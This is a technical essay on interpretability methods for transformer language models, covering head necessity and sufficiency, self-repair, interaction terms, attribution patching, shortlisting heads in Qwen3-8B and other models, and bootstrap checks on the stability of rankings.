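$$Y' - Y = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)Y + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,D_h.$$

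Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. For example, suppose the logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing the direct effect, scaled by 1.02, subtracts 0.51 from the logit. The amplification adds 0.24, which offsets nearly half of that loss, so the logit falls by only 0.27.

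Rushing and Nanda tested this on the kind of text the models had trained on. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 99% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zeros. Across several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Some tokens had extreme shares, so they limited each share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They therefore treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

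The 30% figure also applies to the logit of a single token. Rescaling multiplies the whole endpoint, so it has less effect when the endpoint is small. If the example used a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 12, the amplification would add only 0.06, and the repair would be 10% of the direct effect. Rescaling can also make the loss worse, as it did for head A in the earlier toy model.

When Oskin set the highest-scoring units to zero, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their scores. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining units, which compute something different once the others are gone, but rescaling probably contributes too. Zeroing units shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Oskin measured a single logit, typically about 12, so this scaling may have offset part of the drop. Repeating the removal with the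 normalisation scale frozen would show how much.

Self-repair also varies greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the direct effect on a token and the loss from removing the head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. We therefore can't safely correct a necessity score by assuming that the model always repairs a fixed share of the damage, such as 70%.

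### Necessity as sufficiency plus an interaction

Comparing the necessity and sufficiency tests shows how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. With $I_h$ for the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues define, a component's necessity is

$$N_h = S_h + I_h.$$

Both tests compare the component's base activation with its counterfactual one. They differ only in which prompt the rest of the model is processing, so the interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on that prompt. For the carrier with a backup, sufficiency is 4 and the interaction is −4, so necessity is 0.

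The results for GPT-2 small use counterfactuals with three unrelated names:

| Head | Role | Sufficiency | Interaction | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
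| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 can add 2.575 to the logit difference when the other heads have no useful information about the answer. When they do have it, removing L9H9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Swapping out L9H6 even makes the model slightly better at the task.

A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model is processing the base prompt, and a positive one means it matters more. The sign doesn't indicate which other component is responsible. L10H10 has a negative interaction but doesn't respond to the loss of the name movers. L8H6 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, though L8H6 supports the right answer and L10H7 opposes it.

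### When one direction is enough

The interaction requires two things to change between the prompts: the component's output and the signals that reach later layers without passing through it. If $\delta_h$ and $\delta_r$ are these two changes, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$I_h = \delta_h^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_r.$$

The matrix $\bar{H}$ holds the average second derivatives of the endpoint, which measure how far the later computation is from linear. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. It tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly the same.

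This explains why the necessity and sufficiency rankings agree on some tasks and not on others:

| Task | Change in the counterfactual | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
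| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two tests give almost the same ranking for subject–verb agreement. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, knowing which heads rank highest on one test barely helps predict which rank highest on the other. Choosing a closer counterfactual makes the rankings more similar, but it can also hide components, as exchanging the names hid the induction head L5H5.

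Methods that ignore the interaction can also score better on benchmarks than they deserve. Some benchmarks use artificial transformers compiled from short programs, because their true circuits are known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found almost no interaction in 99 of them.

### Testing sets of components

The interaction of a single component can indicate a possible backup, but finding the backup requires swapping more than one component. For two components A and B,

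$$N_{AB} = N_A + N_B + X_{AB},$$

where $N_{AB}$ is the loss from swapping both and $X_{AB}$ is their cross-interaction. In the toy circuit, the carrier and backup give 4 = 0 + 0 + 4. A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more when the other is missing. A negative one means that each matters less, as with an S-inhibition head and the induction head that feeds it.

Real overlaps are usually partial. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, replacing the output of MLP layer 1 with its average lowered the endpoint by 0.374, and doing the same for MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. An earlier account described most of the early MLP layers as a chain in which each depends on those before it. A pure chain would have given a negative cross-interaction, meaning a joint drop smaller than the sum.

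Larger sets also have interactions among three or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million possible interaction terms, so nobody can predict the effect of the whole set from separate tests of its members. In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, swapping the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Swapping all 144 heads in the model, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller swap lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

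The other 118 heads account for the difference. Swapping them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they normally help. Once the circuit has been swapped, swapping them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they now push towards the wrong name. This is possibly because they still process a sentence in which "John" occurs twice, but without the circuit that uses this repetition to avoid "John". A larger loss is therefore not always evidence of a more complete set.

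The practical rule is to test sets as well as single components, above all when a component has a high DLA score but low necessity. The procedure needs little new code:

1. Swap the component alone and save the outputs of all later components.
2. Find the later components whose direct contributions rose and so offset the loss.
3. Swap the original component and these responders together, using saved counterfactual activations for all of them.
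4. Repeat while new responders appear, and record the loss at each stage.

Supplying the counterfactual activations in the same run prevents the responders from compensating. Freezing every later component would also prevent this, but it would block the ordinary indirect effects too, so the measurement would be close to DLA. Testing every pair of heads is feasible in GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 pairs, but Qwen3-8B has 662,976.

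Testing only plausible sets of heads can miss flaws in a proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the remaining logit differences. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small discrepancies. A search that added heads to the removed set one by one, to make the discrepancy as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets it found combined heads from several groups, so testing each group separately would have missed them.

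### All 16,384 subsets of fourteen heads

If the pool of components is small enough, researchers can test every set instead of choosing which ones to test. He, Wu and colleagues did this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) for GPT-2 small and for five models with the same architecture. The five shared a training recipe and differed only in their random seed.

He and colleagues used pairs of indirect-object sentences that each repeated a different name and so called for different answers. They ran the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from the second. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. In each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

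| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | L8H4, L10H10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | L8H0, L10H7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | L8H7, L10H5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | L8H6, L10H0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | L8H7, L9H0 |

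At a 90% success threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer, and the other five models need two. No single head comes close to that threshold in any of the models. In GPT-2 small, the best single head succeeds on 7.2% of pairs.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are the three most necessary S-inhibition heads in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests. The set includes none of the name movers, which have the highest DLA scores. This is likely because the S-inhibition heads steer several name-copying heads at once. When one name mover is replaced, the others can still copy the original answer, but replacing the signal they share redirects them together.

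The number of heads depends on the threshold. The set of three in GPT-2 small passes the threshold by half a percentage point, and a 95% threshold would require four heads. At 95%, two of the five seed models would need three heads and the others would still need two. In one of these models, the number at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task barely changed. The number also varies among larger models. Using sequential tests instead of a full enumeration, He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

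These results show which heads can carry an answer, but they don't establish which heads the model needs. The swap inserts a signal for the other answer, which may override heads that would have produced the right answer if the three heads had been uninformative. To test necessity, one would replace the same heads' activations with those from sentences containing three unrelated names and measure how much of the logit difference disappears.

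The smallest set was unique in all six models, but this need not hold for individual predictions. Oskin looked for small sets of neurons and attention channels that could produce a given token with all other neurons and channels at that position set to zero. A typical prediction needed only eight of these 46,080 units. Starting the search from a random set often led to a different set. The two sets had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.31 and shared no units in a fifth of cases. Such predictions are overdetermined, meaning that more than one set of units in the model can produce them.

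### What "necessary" means when either component would do

Consider a hospital with mains electricity and a generator that starts when the mains fails. The lights stay on without the mains, and they stay on without the generator. It would be odd to conclude that neither has anything to do with the lights. The carrier and backup present the same problem, and "necessary" could mean at least three things:

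| Meaning | Test | Carrier | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour fails without this component | Swap it alone and let the rest respond | no | no |
| The behaviour fails without a set that needs this component | Swap the set, then the set without this component | yes | yes |
| The behaviour fails without it if the others stay as they were | Swap it and hold the others at their base values | yes | no |

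Joshi and colleagues' definition, that the output would have been different without the component, fits the meaning in the top row. Wang and colleagues justified each head in their circuit by a criterion closer to the middle row, that the head matters once some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads met this criterion, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

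The bottom row describes which component was responsible for the output on a particular run. McGrath and colleagues suggest that actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event, could help assign this responsibility. Some versions of the theory hold other factors at their actual values. In the toy circuit, this means keeping the backup at 0 while swapping the carrier, which reduces the output by 4. For a component that writes straight to the logits, the result is the direct effect, so a high contrastive DLA score is reasonable evidence that the component was responsible on that run.

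If two components are both active and either is enough, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, removing one doesn't change the output, even with the other components held fixed. In that circuit's first stage, only the pair is necessary.

"Necessary" without qualification best fits the top row, because most readers will take it to mean that removing the component stops the behaviour. Anyone trying to disable a behaviour by deleting a head also needs to know whether removal stops it. If only the joint swap works, the accurate claim is that a named set of components is jointly necessary. That claim also requires showing that no smaller part of the set passes the joint test, since any set that contains the trigger will pass.

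By this standard, L9H9 supplies much of the answer in GPT-2 small but isn't necessary for it. The name movers and the heads that respond when they are removed may be jointly necessary. The loss of 4.75 from swapping the whole circuit can't establish this, because the circuit also includes the four S-inhibition heads, and changing those alone reversed the model's answer.

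## How to choose which components to test

An interchange intervention takes at least one extra run of the model for every component and every pair of prompts, whereas direct logit attribution (DLA) scores all the components from runs the researcher needs anyway. In a large model, most researchers therefore swap only a small fraction of the components, and their findings depend heavily on how they choose them.

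### What it costs to test everything

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. For 120 pairs of prompts, DLA takes one run per prompt, or 240 in all. Testing a head takes one swapped run per pair for necessity and another for sufficiency, so testing every head both ways takes 2 × 120 × 1,152 = 276,480 swapped runs, while testing only ten heads takes 2,400. Frank counts four runs per head and pair, or 552,960 for all heads, but that counts the two unswapped runs again for every head.

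*reward-lens* reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. For a single pair, attributing the score to all the components took about 10 seconds, and swapping all 64 attention and MLP layers in one direction took about 30 minutes, or 28 seconds per swap. At that speed, the 276,480 runs would take 90 days, while DLA on all 120 pairs would take 20 minutes. Much of the 28 seconds is probably overhead, so better code could shorten the 90 days a great deal, but it would not reduce the number of runs.

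### Why DLA alone makes a poor shortlist

Ranking the components by DLA and swapping only the top few reduces the number of interventions, but it misses the components that act through others, which are the ones an intervention is most needed to find. In Qwen3-8B, a DLA shortlist would have to include a quarter of the heads to reach L17.H17.

Frank ran into this problem in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Using a DLA screen, he found L77.H47, a head near the end of the model's 80 layers, with a necessity of 1.3%. He then used a different screen and found L26.H40, in the first third of the model, with a necessity of 2.0%. Someone who had used only DLA would have reported the less necessary head. The difference is small, though, and L26.H40's sufficiency was slightly negative, so Frank calls it a candidate and not a trigger.

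The other screen compares each prompt with a version written in a substitution cipher, which the model learns from examples in the prompt. A head that responds to the topic should produce a different output when the cipher hides the topic. Frank projects each head's output onto the direction that separates sensitive from harmless prompts, and scores the head by how much its average projection changes under the cipher. This takes three runs per pair, regardless of the number of heads. Because the direction isn't tied to any output token, the screen can detect signals that later heads use. It ranks L17.H17 57th in Qwen3-8B, which is far better than 292nd but still too low for a top-50 shortlist. In Phi-4-mini, it ranks the proposed trigger 4th of 768 heads.

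Frank chose L17.H17 for the interchange test in Qwen3-8B by yet another method. After the DLA screen, he weakened the part of each head's activation that writes along the sensitive-versus-harmless direction and measured how much more likely the harmless answer became. He then ran the interchange test on the ten heads with the largest effects. L22.H7 ranked first, closing 8.8% of the gap. L17.H17, on which the paper's main finding rests, ranked sixth with 1.8%, so a shortlist of five would have excluded it.

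### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in a 2023 post of that name, estimates the effect of every swap at once. Let $c_h$ be the activation of component $h$ on the base prompt $x$, and $c'_h$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt $x'$. The estimates of necessity and sufficiency are

$$\hat N_h = \nabla_{c_h} Y(x)\cdot (c_h - c'_h), \qquad \hat S_h = \nabla_{c_h} Y(x')\cdot (c_h - c'_h).$$

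Multiplying the gradient $\nabla_{c_h} Y$ (the endpoint's rate of change) by the difference between the two activations assumes that this rate is constant between them. One backward pass (the calculation normally used in training) gives the gradient for all components at all positions. Both estimates together need two forward and two backward passes per pair, or 480 passes for 120 pairs.

The gradient includes indirect routes as well as the direct one. Cutting every route through later components and freezing the final scale would reduce $\hat N_h$ to the difference between the component's DLA scores on the two prompts. Saha Roy's programming error came close to doing this because it left only the direct path.

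The straight-line assumption can fail badly. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two causes of false negatives, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and Mary's attention score is 10 higher. The softmax then gives Mary 99.995% of the attention, and a small change in the scores makes almost no difference. If a swap reverses the lead to −10, Mary's share falls to 0.005%, but the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 0.09 percentage points. *AtP\** corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly for changes in queries and keys.

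The other cause is cancellation. If a component's direct effect is −2.0 and later components offset 1.6 of it, the true effect of swapping the component is −0.4. An estimate that overstates the offset by a quarter puts it at 2.0 and predicts no effect. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and average the absolute scores, so that an accidental cancellation is unlikely to survive every repetition.

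The gradient can also produce false positives. In the earlier circuit with a backup that writes max(0, 4 × trigger − carrier), the quantity inside the maximum is exactly 0 on the base prompt, and common software sets the slope there to 0. The gradient therefore leaves out the backup's response and gives the carrier a necessity of 4, although the real swap doesn't reduce the output. An exact test corrects a false positive but can't recover a component that the screen has already discarded, so a shortlist should be too long rather than too short.

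### How well the estimates match exact swaps

The best recent check of attribution patching against exact patching is in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, where Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They scrambled the pattern in the prompt, patched in each head's average activation from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

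Layer-wise target propagation needs no counterfactual prompt. Like DLA, it starts from the answer token's unembedding vector, but it then carries that vector backwards through a simplified, linear version of each layer. This gives a direction at every component that represents both direct and indirect routes to the answer, and the component's score is its projection onto that direction. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with exact patching on indirect-object sentences.

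| Agreement with exact patching | Attribution patching | Target propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Heads compared | 5,120 | 1,024 |
| Correlation of effect sizes (Pearson) | 0.983 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of ranks (Spearman) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Shared heads in the top 20 | 95% | 70% |

In both cases the effect sizes agree much better than the ranks. A few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, whereas the rank correlation gives equal weight to the hundreds or thousands of heads whose effects are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. The top of the ranking matters most for a shortlist, and attribution patching found 19 of the exact top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150.

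Jantsch and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.905 among the heads that had a real effect. That figure is of limited use for choosing a shortlist, because those heads have not yet been identified at that stage. Their method also misses heads that work by suppressing rival answers, because it traces only the answer's own logit. Its advantage is speed on long texts. On passages with questions, it took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. On short factual sentences, it took 5 seconds and activation patching took 15.

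The models and tasks in the table differ, so the results don't show that attribution patching is the better method. Jantsch and colleagues compared the two methods in the same model by removing and restoring top-ranked components. The methods scored similarly on indirect-object sentences (combined scores of 84.4 for attribution patching and 86.9 for target propagation), but target propagation scored much higher on factual sentences.

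A more serious limit is that Pinier and colleagues tested a form of sufficiency. The close match doesn't establish that $\hat N_h$ would find the necessary heads equally well, and rankings by sufficiency and by necessity can differ greatly. Their removal tests give some reassurance that the heads with the highest patching scores were jointly important, even if few would have mattered alone. Setting the top 125 to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level of guessing among four options.

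Saha Roy found gradient scores less reliable for ordering heads, calling them "only moderately faithful to exact effects". At each decision, Saha Roy used these scores to pick 40 of Qwen3-14B's 1,600 heads for exact ablation, and added the 16 heads that had ranked highest overall so far. For decisions between similar diagnosis codes, exact ablation of these 56 heads changed the order of the top heads. Still, removing the gradient ranking's top eight heads for these decisions eliminated 63% of the model's preference for the code it had written, while removing eight random heads eliminated almost none.

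Attention patterns can be a badly misleading way to screen components, although they take little compute and are easy to interpret. In the sequence task, many heads attend to the one symbol that occurs only once, which is often the right answer. Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-70B by how closely they matched this pattern and removed the top 800. The model barely needed these heads. Removing them lowered accuracy only to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%.

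### When attribution predicts intervention

DLA isn't always a bad guide, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* states a condition under which it works. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in the logit difference between two kinds of prompt. For a set of heads $H$, let $F(H)$ be the sum of their contrastive DLA scores, and let $N(H)$ be the amount by which the gap shrinks when the heads' outputs are set to zero. If everything that the attribution leaves out changes the gap by at most $\varepsilon$, then

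$$|N(H) - F(H)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The same bound holds for patching in average activations from the other kind of prompt, provided that $\varepsilon$ also covers the effects that the attribution leaves out there, mainly the response of later components and the rescaling by the final normalisation. The theorem therefore follows almost directly from the definitions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* states that a small $\varepsilon$ is an extra assumption, which the additive structure of the residual stream doesn't guarantee.

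We can use the bound to decide how long the shortlist has to be. Suppose we want every head whose removal changes the gap by at least 0.5, and we know $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.3 for any single head. Every such head must have an attribution of at least 0.2 in absolute value, so we can drop the rest. If $\varepsilon$ could be 0.5 or more, we can't drop any head. For the trigger in the trigger-and-carrier circuit, which has an attribution of 0 and an effect of 4, $\varepsilon$ is at least 4. But measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the interventions that the shortlist was meant to avoid. The assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small is most plausible for heads in the last layer, because only the last MLP layer and the normalisation come after them.

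The possible error as a share of the gap is $\varepsilon/|\Delta|$, so attribution is less trustworthy when the behaviour is weak. In the paper's experiments, prompts contain different numbers of the symbols B and C, and the gap is the resulting change in preference between two answer words. The gap was 0.239 when all the Bs came first and 3.184 when the symbols were in random order. An error of 0.2 would be 84% of the smaller gap and 6% of the larger one.

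A companion theorem says how much data fixes the shortlist. With $n$ independent pairs and $K$ heads, all the average attributions lie within

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}$$

of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\nu$ limits how much a head's score varies between pairs. The top $m$ heads are certain to be the right ones, at that level of confidence, if the gap in score between ranks $m$ and $m+1$ exceeds $2\eta$. For 1,152 heads, 120 pairs and 95% confidence, $2\eta$ is about $0.85\nu$. Neighbouring heads in a long ranking are rarely that far apart, so the guarantee will seldom apply. It also covers only the attribution ranking. If DLA is missing an indirect route, more prompts will produce the same wrong shortlist more reliably.

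In practice, cumulative attribution matched the effects of intervention well on this task. In Pythia-410M, its correlation was 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of removal and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effects of patching, across 500 sampled sets of heads for each ordering of the symbols. These correlations are much higher than the one of about zero that Saha Roy found for single heads. The correlations for sets may be high partly because the interventions acted only at the final token position, which excludes many indirect routes. If the sampled sets varied in size, that could also raise the correlations, because larger sets would tend to score higher on both measures.

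The search in that paper kept the 192 heads with the largest attributions, half of the model's 384. Single-head interventions reduced these to 48, and a greedy search, which adds the most useful remaining head at each step, built sets of up to 12. Removing the final sets reduced the gap by 65.5% to 91.6%, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets from the same layers. Keeping half the heads makes a DLA screen much less likely to discard important heads, although the screen still excludes heads that act only at earlier positions.

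### A staged search with held-out confirmation

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, gives a good model for the whole process. The task was copying in Qwen2.5-7B. After a prompt like "A red, B blue, C green, … B", the model should prefer "blue" to the two other colours. Before examining any heads, Erramilli limited the study to prompts on which the model already favoured the right word by a clear margin, which kept 85% of them, and divided a selection of these into separate banks for each later step. The search then went as follows:

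1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more they attend to the right word than to the others.
2. Remove each of the top 32 heads separately, on new prompts, by replacing its output with an average.
3. Select eight heads by the lower end of a bootstrap interval for their effects, taking at most two from any layer.
4. Remove all eight together on 256 further prompts, and compare the loss with that from eight control heads.

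Selecting by the lower end of the interval favours heads with dependable effects. A head with an average effect of 0.30 and an interval starting at 0.22 would rank above one with an average of 0.40 and an interval starting at 0.05.

The new prompts in the last step matter because selection exaggerates effects. If 32 heads had no effect at all and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the largest measured effect would still be about 0.2 on average. On fresh prompts it would fall back towards zero. (Correcting the significance test for the number of candidates is another way to deal with this.)

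Each control head came from the same layer as a selected head and shared its keys and values, but showed little of the attention pattern used for the ranking. Erramilli matched the controls on attention and output size without looking at the effect of removing them. Removing the selected heads lowered the right word's lead by 3.454, compared with 0.170 for the controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 3.053 to 3.520. When zeros were used as the replacement instead of averages, the drops were 4.080 and 0.528, so the result doesn't depend on which of the two is used.

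This is strong evidence that the eight heads are jointly necessary for much of the preference on prompts of this kind, but it doesn't show that each head is needed, because the confirmation removed them together. The weak point is the ranking by attention. Copying circuits often use previous-token heads, like those in the indirect-object circuit. Such a head may not attend especially to the right word from the end of the prompt, so it would never be selected for ablation.

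For a claim about necessity, I would keep Erramilli's stages but replace the first ranking with attribution patching in both directions, and add the highest DLA scorers, since they are the likely direct writers. It is also worth swapping some heads drawn at random from the rest. With 1,152 heads and 120 pairs divided into three groups of 40, the budget might look like this:

| Stage | Components | Passes |
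|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and DLA | all 1,152 heads | 160 |
| Exact swaps in both directions | 40 shortlisted, 60 random | 8,000 |
| Confirmation in both directions | 8 selected, 8 controls | 1,280 |

The total, including the ordinary runs for the second and third groups, is 9,600 passes, about 3.5% of the number needed to test everything. Swapping the selected heads together adds 80 more.

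### What to conclude about an untested component

A component's necessity is unknown if nobody has swapped it. A low DLA score shows only that the component contributed little directly to the answer's logit. A low attribution-patching score is better evidence that a swap would have little effect, but saturated attention or cancellation could still make the score low when the effect is large.

For example, the cipher screen ranked L31.H3 first in Qwen3-8B, but Frank never swapped it, so it could be more necessary than L17.H17 or not necessary at all.

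If none of the 60 random heads in the budget above has a noticeable effect, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the heads outside the shortlist do. In Qwen3-8B, that could still be about 55 heads. Lowering the limit to 1%, or 11 heads, would require testing about 300 random heads.

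## Checking that a ranking survives a change of prompts

A shortlist also depends on the prompts used to produce it. In Qwen3-8B, direct logit attribution (DLA) ranked head L17.H17 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120. The bootstrap estimates how much such ranks can vary by recomputing the ranking on many random resamples of the existing pairs, so it needs no new prompts.

### Resampling the pairs

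1. Save every component's score on every matched pair.
2. Draw as many pairs as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average each component's scores over the drawn pairs and list the top K.
4. Compute the Jaccard overlap between this list and the full-sample list.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times, then report the mean overlap and a low percentile, such as the fifth.

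Resampling draws whole pairs because each score is a contrast between two matched prompts. Drawing the prompts separately would match a sensitive question with the harmless version of a different question, bringing back the variation that matching was meant to remove. Resampling uses saved scores, so it needs no further runs of the model. If the researcher fitted a direction or a threshold to the same pairs, they should refit it on each resample.

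If two lists of $K$ components share $s$ of them, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2K-s}.$$

| Heads shared by two top tens | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.33 |

Two random top tens from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would rarely share a head, so even 0.33 is far above chance. Random lists overlap more when the lists are longer or the model is smaller. Two random sets of 50 from GPT-2 small's 144 heads have an overlap of about 0.21 on average.

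The overlap describes the list as a whole, so the proportion of resamples in which a head appears on the list is more useful for a claim about that head.

Tied scores can inflate the overlap between two lists of top heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared the top ten heads of two models trained to predict steps in proofs, one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores, but much less when the choice was random. For example, suppose only six heads in each model have nonzero scores, with no head in both sets. If the code fills the remaining places with the four lowest-numbered heads, both lists gain the same four, and the overlap rises from 0 to 0.25 (4 shared heads out of 16 distinct ones).

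### Two rankings of the same heads

For DLA on the 24 pairs, the top-ten overlap across Frank's 2,000 resamples was 0.66, so a typical resample replaced about two of the ten heads. He ran the same check on his directional intervention, which weakens each head's output along the direction separating sensitive from harmless prompts. The overlap was 0.92, with a fifth percentile of 0.82. At least nine of the ten heads stayed on the list in about 95% of resamples, and the list didn't change at all in more than half.

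The 0.92 doesn't apply to interchange intervention. Frank ran interchange on only ten heads, so its top ten would be the same in every resample. A better check would be how often L17.H17 ranks first among the ten.

The directional ranking may be steadier because a few heads, led by L22.H7, score much higher than the others. DLA also uses a different rival token for each pair, which may add variation.

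On new, broader prompt sets of 32 and 120 pairs, the same three heads led the directional ranking, but about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed with the set of prompts. If two of the four heads ranked 7th to 10th changed, the top-ten overlap would be about 0.67, well below the 0.92 from resampling.

### An interval for one effect

The same resampling gives an interval for a single effect. Suppose a researcher swaps one head on five base prompts and records the logit difference with and without the swap.

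| Pair | Ordinary run | Head swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

One resample might consist of pairs 2, 4, 4, 1 and 5, with an average loss of 0.42. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples, so we can compute the average for every one. The middle 95% of these averages run from 0.12 to 0.48, which is the 95% bootstrap interval.

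Resampling the two columns separately would give an interval of roughly −1.2 to 1.8, because the logit difference varies much more between prompts than it changes under the swap. Subtracting within each pair removes that variation.

Five pairs are too few for the bootstrap, though, because its intervals are too narrow in very small samples. A standard t-interval for the same losses runs from 0.02 to 0.58. With 120 pairs, this problem with the bootstrap is usually negligible.

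Frank used 20,000 paired resamples to compute intervals for the average change in later heads' DLA scores after L17.H17 was removed. L22.H7's score dropped by 0.028 on average, with an interval of 0.020 to 0.037. The change varied more across individual pairs, since the interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 0.046. That is larger than the average drop, so the score probably rose on a sizeable minority of pairs.

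For a percentage, such as L17.H17's necessity of 1.13%, each resample should recompute both the average effect and the average gap, because both vary.

### Old pairs and fresh pairs

A resample of $n$ pairs misses any given pair with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%. It contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs, which is 15 of Frank's 24 or 76 of his 120. All of these pairs are also in the full sample, so the two lists share much of their data.

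This makes the overlap look better than it would on fresh data. If sampling error typically moves a component's average score by about $s$, the average in a resample differs from the full-sample average by about $s$. Averages from two separate sets of pairs differ by about $\sqrt{2}\,s$, because each has its own error. Comparing resamples with one another restores the factor of $\sqrt{2}$, but every resample still shares whatever is unusual about the original pairs.

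Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits made of edges (the connections between components) and scored the edges with a refined form of attribution patching. For each model and task, they repeated the whole search on 100 resamples and measured the overlap between each pair of resulting circuits. They also ran the search on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives some of the overlaps, with averages over all the models and tasks they tested.

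| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

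On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from the new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to quadruple the error, so the original data probably also differed from the new datasets in size or composition. These results therefore don't establish that the bootstrap is a pessimistic test.

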